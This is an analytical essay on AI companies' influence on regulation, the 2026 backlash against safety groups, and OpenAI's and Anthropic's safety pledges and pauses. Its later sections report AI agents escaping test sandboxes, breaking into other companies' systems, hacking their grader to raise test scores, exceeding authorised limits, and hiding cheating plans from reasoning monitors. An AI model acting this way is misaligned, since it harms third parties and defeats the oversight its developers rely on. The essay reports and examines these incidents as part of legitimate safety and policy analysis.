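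Capture can also produce too little regulation. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about capture in the United States. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen named agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials discuss, as a way companies get what they want. These are opinions, not measurements of influence, but they fit the lobby's record of blocking rules in Washington. The worry about neglected goals also resembles O'Sullivan's complaint.

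### "A.G.I.-ism" and the claim of inevitability

Morozov's criticism goes further than the other three claims, because he thinks AGI would do harm even if it were perfectly safe and its makers perfectly honest. He sees "A.G.I.-ism" as an offshoot of neoliberalism, the doctrine that markets should run as much of society as possible. Margaret Thatcher's slogan was that there is no alternative to the market, and Morozov hears the same message in talk of AGI. He says A.G.I.-ism and neoliberalism share three biases.

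Morozov's "market bias" is the belief that private firms do things better than public bodies. His example is Uber, which used investors' money to offer cheap rides while courting cities that wanted a substitute for public transport. When the investors demanded returns, Uber raised fares on people who had come to depend on it. He expects AI companies to do the same to hospitals, welfare offices and police departments. This could happen even if AGI never exists, just as the blood-testing company Theranos found many customers for a technology that never worked.

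"Adaptation bias" is a preference for helping people cope with a problem over fixing it. In 2017, for example, a technology venture rewarded Chicago commuters for avoiding a subway line at busy times, which was easier than raising money to improve the line. Morozov finds the same bias in Altman's argument for releasing AI early so that institutions have time to adapt. He asks why institutions shouldn't have their own plans for improving human intelligence.

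The "efficiency bias" favors measurable results over social purposes. A university may keep a course on Renaissance history that attracts few students because it thinks somebody should teach the subject. Morozov fears that an AI trained on the university's records would rate the course as merely inefficient. He would prefer the government to fund a "Manhattan Project" for culture and education.

Walter Donway replied to him on the free-market website Econlib. He thinks the essay is really an attack on capitalism and that a few recent companies are a poor sample of what markets do. Private enterprise, he writes, has given people plentiful food, housing, transport and life-saving drugs. He adds that AI start-ups can only offer their products for sale and cannot force them on public institutions.

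Donway is right about Morozov's examples. Morozov chose Uber and Theranos because they suited his argument, and someone arguing the opposite could choose antibiotics. But the freedom to refuse a product is less valuable once a hospital has reorganised around it, and the patients never had that freedom. Donway ends by remarking on Silicon Valley's cosy relationships with politicians, which should make a believer in free markets worry about companies writing their own rules.

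The economist Dean Baker objects from the left that Morozov treats the market as if it came in only one form. The American government's contract with the vaccine maker Moderna could have left the company's staff free to share their knowledge with anyone in the world. Baker argues that such a contract would have been just as capitalist as the actual one, but would have led to cheaper vaccines and fewer billionaires. Public bodies could similarly buy AI on terms that make it easy to change suppliers, which would protect them from much of what happened to Uber's customers.

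In his argument about market bias, Morozov also predicts that prices will rise steeply once customers are dependent. So far, competition has mostly lowered the price of using a model of any given ability. Prices could still rise if investors lose patience or the number of competitors shrinks.

O'Sullivan describes how people make AGI seem inevitable. He says experts have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades since at least the middle of the last century. Such a date is near enough to justify huge investments and far enough away that nobody has to answer for it. In his view, executives who say that nobody can stop progress really mean "you can't stop us". AI Now adds that the belief that AGI is inevitable gives governments an excuse for inaction, on the grounds that if one company doesn't build it, another will. It cites as a precedent the Strategic Computing Initiative of the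 1980s, which failed by its own standards. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the programme, partly from fear that Japan would dominate AI.

The present forecasts are easier to check than O'Sullivan suggests. Belsunces Gonçalves collects several with dates only a few years away. In 2011 Shane Legg gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028. In September 2024 Altman expected superintelligence in "a few thousand days", which points to early 2030 if he meant two thousand and late 2032 if three. Hassabis has said that AGI will begin to happen in 2030. The greater danger is that somebody will declare success early, since there is no agreed test.

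Warnings of doom also contribute less to the sense of inevitability than these critics think. Yudkowsky and Soares give more alarming warnings than any company does, yet they insist that governments can stop the work. Trump calls the danger a hoax and still treats AI as a race that America must win. The argument that somebody else will build AGI anyway is what makes it seem inevitable, and people can accept that argument whether or not they fear extinction. Amodei weakened it when he asked companies to slow down together, which implies that they can.

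### Alexander's reply

In October 2026 Scott Alexander tried to rebut the whole accusation in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Alexander (2026) calls the claims about hype, distraction and regulatory capture "clearly false", but doesn't discuss inevitability.

He first argues that experts without ties to the big companies are just as worried. If the fear were corporate propaganda, independent researchers should be calmer. He cites the AI Impacts survey and says most of its respondents are academics with no company affiliation. He also names Hinton and Bengio, and points out that LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

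This is good evidence that the fear exists outside the companies. It doesn't show that outsiders are "just as concerned", because Alexander gives no comparable survey of people inside them. Hinton is also an odd example of an unaffiliated expert, since he worked at Google until 2023, as Alexander mentions.

People who left AI companies provide better evidence that warnings of doom are sincere. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. People rarely give up that much money to promote a former employer. Their sacrifices are weaker evidence that the colleagues who stayed are sincere, because those colleagues get richer as the company grows.

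Alexander's strongest evidence is about timing. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in the technology industry, he took part in a debate with Yudkowsky and others on how to deal with the danger of superintelligence. A record of it runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped the organisations building AI could cooperate.

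That same year Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. According to the New Yorker, which Alexander quotes, Hedley showed executives how a coalition of laboratories might avoid a catastrophic race and eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Amodei's proposals of September 2026 closely resemble that plan, so he can't have invented them to help Anthropic sell shares. Altman also published his blog post about the danger ten months before OpenAI opened.

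Alexander also argues that such plots would be "incredibly dumb", and the public's reaction supports him. Mowshowitz quotes polling from September 2026 in which 64 percent of voters thought AI could threaten humanity's survival, and large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action. A company that wanted light regulation and friendly customers would probably not choose to provoke that reaction.

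All of this makes it very unlikely that the most prominent people giving these warnings are lying. But a sincere belief can be profitable. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 out of a fear that was probably real, and the decision brought the company and its model a great deal of publicity. Alexander describes Amodei in those years as constantly insisting that OpenAI's work was too dangerous to release.

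Companies can also profit from warnings of doom because of how investors choose what to fund. A founder who sincerely thinks AI could become powerful enough to end humanity will usually also think it could earn more than any product in history. A venture capitalist looking for enormous markets will find that founder attractive without sharing the fear. Over time, the founders with the most dramatic beliefs may get the most money, even if none of them exaggerates and nobody plans it.

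Sincerity also doesn't guarantee that someone's proposals are fair. Altman reversed his advice on licences between 2023 and 2025. If his beliefs about the danger stayed much the same, something else changed his advice, and his company's interests are an obvious candidate. The best way to judge a proposed rule is to look at whom it binds and how much it burdens them, because its supporters' motives can't show whether it is fair.

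### The campaign against safety groups

In September 2026 accelerationists made a different accusation, that the groups warning about AI want to control it. Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September in a series of posts that had 173 million views by the 25th. Expecting the usual suspicion, he wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt", according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*. Amodei's essay followed four days later.

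President Trump called the danger a hoax, and official Defense Department accounts published the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", as Yáñez-Richards reports. A White House memo mocked effective altruists' concern for animals by accusing them of preferring "shrimp over families", according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). The New York Post called the movement a "wacky cult". Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, answered that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand them.

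The Dossier gives the most careful version of the charge. It grants that most "doomers" are sincere and divides them into ideologues, who would like to halt AI entirely, and companies such as Anthropic, which say the risk is manageable under their supervision. It argues that the ideologues know they probably won't get a halt, so they will settle for a few approved developers overseen by like-minded experts. Both camps would then have made themselves permanent gatekeepers.

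The Future of Life Institute's two letters call for a pause on the strongest models and a ban on superintelligence, either of which would hit Anthropic and OpenAI hardest. This counts against the claim that safety groups warn of doom to help their friends in the industry. The claim is more convincing when applied to inspectors. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories, and many people qualified for the job belong to the same small network as the companies' founders. An inspector who shares a company's funders and friends isn't fully independent. Governments could deal with this by choosing and paying the inspectors themselves.

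The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* goes further than The Dossier and alleges a premeditated effort. It relies on the timing of events and the organisers' connections. On 21 July, by the article's account, OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents. Two days later Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and on 28 July some 1,300 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter asking the government to slow automated AI development. Two non-profits with ties to effective altruism, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter. Page Hedley is one of Guidelight's leaders.

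Hedley was already proposing cooperation between laboratories in 2017, so it isn't surprising that he had a similar idea ready when OpenAI's agents broke into another company. People who have wanted a law for years usually act quickly after an accident, which seems a simpler explanation than a plot. The Stanford Review is right to report that these groups are organised and share donors. But it wrongly names Jaan Tallinn as the current leader of the Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark heads, and that mistake is a reason to check the other connections it draws.

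*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) scrutinises the accusers in the same way. Tyler Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 Twitter posts and identify dozens of accounts spreading the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a doomer cult, linking AI safety to the "woke left", and criticising METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Posts in all nine categories spiked just after Coxon's resignation.

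Johnston attributes much of the activity to people connected with the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast, and political groups including Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. He concludes that the accusers are running the sort of well-funded influence campaign they claim to expose. He also found accounts that post often but have no known industry ties, and a few critics on the left who dismiss the fears as hype.

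Johnston is himself an advocate who runs the Midas Project. He admits that many well-funded groups are trying to spread warnings about AI and that they deserve scepticism too. Because he looked for accounts that were making these attacks, his sample can't show how much of the public's doubt about AI safety came from the industry. A sudden spike is also weak evidence of coordination, because thousands of people will comment on the same news on the same day without anyone directing them. The Stanford Review's timeline has the same weakness.

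Payments are better evidence than timing, and both sides have made them. Marketing agencies working for Build American AI, Leading the Future's non-profit, offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat. Obsolete reports that the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who received one of the offers, discovered this. *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, by Lorenz and Johnston, links the same non-profit to an account called "Doomers are dumb". The account appeared ten days after Build American AI filed its incorporation papers, and later began posting about AI on the same day as JonathanDoomer, the fake critic it argued with.

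On the other side, Irreplaceable pays organisers $2,000 a week to prepare student walkouts against AI at more than 100 colleges, according to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*. One Irreplaceable strategist also works for the Center for AI Safety. Staff from the center founded Humans First, which tried to interest conservatives in AI safety, and the center has received more than $12 million from Moskovitz's foundation, The Dossier reports. Neither Irreplaceable nor Build American AI discloses its donors.

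## Have the builders kept their promise to put safety first?

The case for building AGI rests on the builders' promise to hold back whenever safety requires it. OpenAI and Anthropic both turned this promise into specific pledges, all of which had lapsed or weakened by summer 2026. But both companies then slowed some of their work after their own systems broke into other organisations' computers.

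### The early pledges

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. In OpenAI's 2023 plan, Altman cited this clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as giving the company the right incentives.

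OpenAI's Charter offers to step aside and help a rival, but it lets OpenAI judge whether the rival shares its values and how close it is to AGI, and it leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements". OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause. The new principles it published in April 2026 omit the offer, and Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman had written that month that AGI has a "ring of power" to it, and that the only solution was to share the technology widely so that nobody had the ring. On that view, it would be a mistake to help any single project win, however careful it was. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, clause included, so it is unclear which text the company means to follow.

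OpenAI removed its cap on returns when it restructured in 2025. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the word "safely" also disappeared from the company's mission statement then. The missing word is weaker evidence of a broken promise than it seems, because the mission sentence in the 2018 Charter doesn't contain it either.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. The team was to work on "superalignment", the problem of aligning machines much more intelligent than people. Ten months later, in May 2024, its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that the team never received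 anything close to the promised share.

OpenAI had promised 20 percent of the computing power it owned in 2023, so keeping the pledge would have become easier every year. If its computing power tripled each year, the promised amount would be less than 7 percent of the total after one year and about 2 percent after two.

Anthropic's main pledge was its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability, such as being able to give real help to someone making a biological weapon, and the safeguards that each level required. Anthropic promised to test its models regularly and to pause if one reached a level before the safeguards were ready. No other pledge came closer to the promise to build AGI "once made safe", because the pause depended on the safeguards, whatever competitors were doing.

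Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It dropped the promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards and, according to Semafor, would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies on published risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. Its defenders argue that Anthropic can do more good by being open about the dangers of its models, setting out what the whole industry would have to do, and inviting outsiders to judge its case.

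They have a point, since one company's pause may achieve little if several others carry on. But the new condition for a pause will rarely hold. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei wrote in November that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The revision also undermines Anthropic's reason for existing. Its founders argued that a careful company at the frontier would behave better under competitive pressure than a careless one, but under the new policy, how careful Anthropic can be depends on how fast its competitors move.

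### The incidents and the first pauses

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause AI development. OpenAI had argued the day before that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must determine the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic wanted an international mechanism, loosely modelled on nuclear arms control, that would let laboratories show credibly that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted Anthropic's sincerity. "I think he wants to keep going full speed ahead," he said of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

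The next month OpenAI's agents got out of a locked test environment and broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said it was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". Anthropic then disclosed that its models had also reached outside systems without permission during tests.

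OpenAI later admitted to a large gap in its monitoring. It had concentrated on the internal use of its strongest models and on its most advanced training runs, and had not monitored every job in which a model could use tools, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). This was an ordinary security failure, since the need to monitor a model that can hack does not depend on any theory of superintelligence.

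The new system examines a model's internal activity at every token, or small unit of text, that the model produces and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI wrote in August that the stricter standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

Both companies also stopped some of their work. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results.

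| 2026 | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Its riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days |
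| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next generation of models | At least six weeks |

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI's August pauses were a response to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk, the highest in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI later confirmed that the model had reached this level and began releasing it on 3 September, with restrictions on its hacking abilities.

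Later in September OpenAI paused training again, because a research model had exploited a configuration error and got limited access to the internet. At the end of the month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

### A letter, a resignation and an essay

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had signed too. Willison (2026) gives a count of 1,324 signatures, including those of Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

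The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world has no way to slow down together. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly endorses the request and stresses that it is about preparing for the future. OpenAI supported the statement as a company, saying that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

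A simple game shows why the signers wanted tools instead of promises. Suppose two companies each get 3 points if both slow down and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 points and the other gets nothing. Each company scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 point instead of 3. Now suppose a government fines each company 2 points for racing, which it can do only if inspectors can detect who is racing. Racing alone then earns 2 points, and slowing down becomes the better choice whatever the other company does.

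Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, was much more hostile to the companies than the employees who signed in July had been. TPR reported that he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The July signatories had treated the companies as trapped by competition, whereas Coxon held the companies responsible for their actions.

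Four days later, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly, so that efforts to prevent harm could keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents had acted like a "fanatically devoted collective", going after targets nobody had given them and trying to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

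Amodei's plan had three steps:

- Every leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, and Anthropic committed to this step at once.
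- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stood in the way.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Amodei also explained why he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so studying alignment in them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models do show faults such as deception, and he thought that studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Builders had long cited the value of studying capable models as a reason to build more of them, but Amodei now cited it as a reason to spend longer on each one. This is close to what Nate Soares had recommended, though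 Amodei did not want to halt training.

### The replies

Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said this had been "a primary topic" of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He promised that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too. Hassabis also expressed support.

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk backed Amodei too, but said research itself was unlikely to slow. He added that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about either of Amodei's fears, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, and a company can use a model to build its successor without releasing it.

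Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither reply fully endorsed the plan. It also pointed to a commercial tension, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and xAI had raised $20 billion to build faster.

Jensen Huang opposed a slowdown and argued for light regulation. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. This approach would let each company decide for itself when to wait. It might fail if the companies were under pressure to hurry, as their own employees had just said they were.

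President Trump flatly rejected the proposed slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Alberto Romero quotes both in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* and concludes that the slowdown won't happen. Later in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but it doesn't limit the speed of development.

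### What has happened since October

Before OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its own research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that the agents found unknown flaws in the software, escaped from their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and restricted internet access. It said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

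Three weeks later, METR and another outside evaluator, Redwood Research, announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. In November METR published findings that the company was improving its models nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic also said it had reached the threshold it had set for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The same month, it released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and sold shares to the public for the first time.

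On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced further steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had delayed training its next generation of models from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work was not far enough along. It had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment and security, and was moving more than 100 others. It had paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better tools for blocking misuse. After training any model that advanced the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model in research on improving future ones.

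Amodei presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He said self-regulation was not enough and proposed a federal law that would apply only to frontier companies. They would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new model or using it internally, and regulators could block dangerous models at either stage. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.

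Anthropic's wait is therefore less than a quarter of the shortest one its chief executive wants the law to impose. Olle Häggström is scathing about this in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He had earlier compared the industry to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei to someone who suggests slowing to 50. He now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure, and that the driver needs to stop. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability, in which case Anthropic's 14-day waits would add only 84 days in total.

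The delay would be shorter still, because Anthropic can keep using its previous model while it waits. Suppose the previous model makes research go twice as fast as it would without AI, and the new one would make it go three times as fast. In 14 days the company then does 28 days' worth of unaided research instead of 42. With the new model it could make up the missing 14 in less than five days. If the new model would make research ten times as fast, the delay would be about 11 days. So the rule slows a company most when a new model is much better than the last one, which is the case Amodei fears. Even then, the wait is probably more useful for testing than for slowing research.

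Mowshowitz praises both companies for promising to let evaluators in, but writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the commitment has "not entirely survived contact with reality". He says the companies admit evaluators but don't give them the full access an employee has, partly to protect intellectual property. He also thinks a company could easily write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed very little.

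On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman published one proposing shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Google DeepMind seemed less worried about self-improvement. A day earlier, it had credited the process with a leap in its Gemini models' performance, Constantin reported. In Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further than any of the companies and ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

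### Do the pauses show that the promise binds?

The builders can argue that they stopped when it mattered. No law required OpenAI to hold back its largest training run or shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but it did both while competing with a company about as strong as itself. Anthropic had gone public only days before it delayed its next models, and no incident had forced the delay.

Amodei also thinks that good examples spread. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The embedded evaluators are some evidence for this, since OpenAI adopted the idea almost immediately.

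The critics can point out that almost every pause came after a failure, and that OpenAI found out about the worst failure from its victim. A company whose agents have attacked outsiders has to worry about lawsuits, regulators and customers, so it might well pause for a few weeks even if it had never promised anything. OpenAI's agents got out again in September, after it had strengthened its controls. Both companies kept releasing frontier models throughout the autumn, as the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* points out.

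Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence of good faith, because the company could have avoided it. But in some respects the company gave up little by waiting. It had just released two models, and its shares rose on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently did not expect six weeks to do much damage.

OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have kept their promise only in part. They have slowed down for days or weeks, usually after something had gone wrong, and made real sacrifices to do so. But neither has kept a pledge that could have made it lose its place in the race. OpenAI's new principles omit its offer to step aside, and Anthropic dropped its duty to pause before any competitor's actions had put it to the test.

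Amodei still writes that if Anthropic came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he thinks AI can be built safely or how he would discover that he was wrong. The policy that Anthropic abandoned in February had addressed the second point by stating in advance which test results would make the company pause.

### Can safety work keep up?

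Slowing down helps only if researchers make good use of the time. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on automated alignment researchers, AI systems that do safety research. If such systems work well, the progress that makes models more dangerous will also speed up research on controlling them. OpenAI has a similar hope for security and expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models.

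The approach is most promising where people can easily check the results. An engineer can confirm that a security flaw exists and that a repair works. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is much harder to check whether a system cleverer than its testers has the right aims. A flawed automated researcher might also produce safety methods with flaws its human supervisors can't see.

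Even in security, a long list of repairs doesn't show how many flaws remain. Statisticians can estimate the number by comparing two independent searches. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws and another finds 10, of which 5 are already on the first list. Since the first team had found half of the second team's flaws, it probably found about half of all the flaws. That suggests a total of about 80, of which the two teams have missed 35. The true number is likely to be higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. Nobody has published the figures needed to do this calculation for OpenAI, but METR and Redwood's discovery of new vulnerabilities suggests that OpenAI's own search had missed a fair number.

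There is also evidence that one important safety method is getting weaker. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can search this text for signs of cheating or deception. OpenAI found that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. In an earlier experiment, from 2025, its researchers penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, and the model learned to leave the plans out and went on cheating. Developers can avoid that mistake, but reasoning could also become less readable for other reasons, such as training that rewards shorter answers. The new monitors that examine a model's internal activity don't depend on what it writes, so they might make up for some of the loss. OpenAI has yet to show that they would catch a model that was trying to hide.

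The encouraging result comes from Anthropic and the worrying one from OpenAI, and both companies sell the models. OpenAI's finding is somewhat easier to trust because it is bad for OpenAI's business, while Anthropic benefits if people believe that AI can make AI safe. Outside evaluators could check both results only with the kind of access that Mowshowitz says the companies still withhold.
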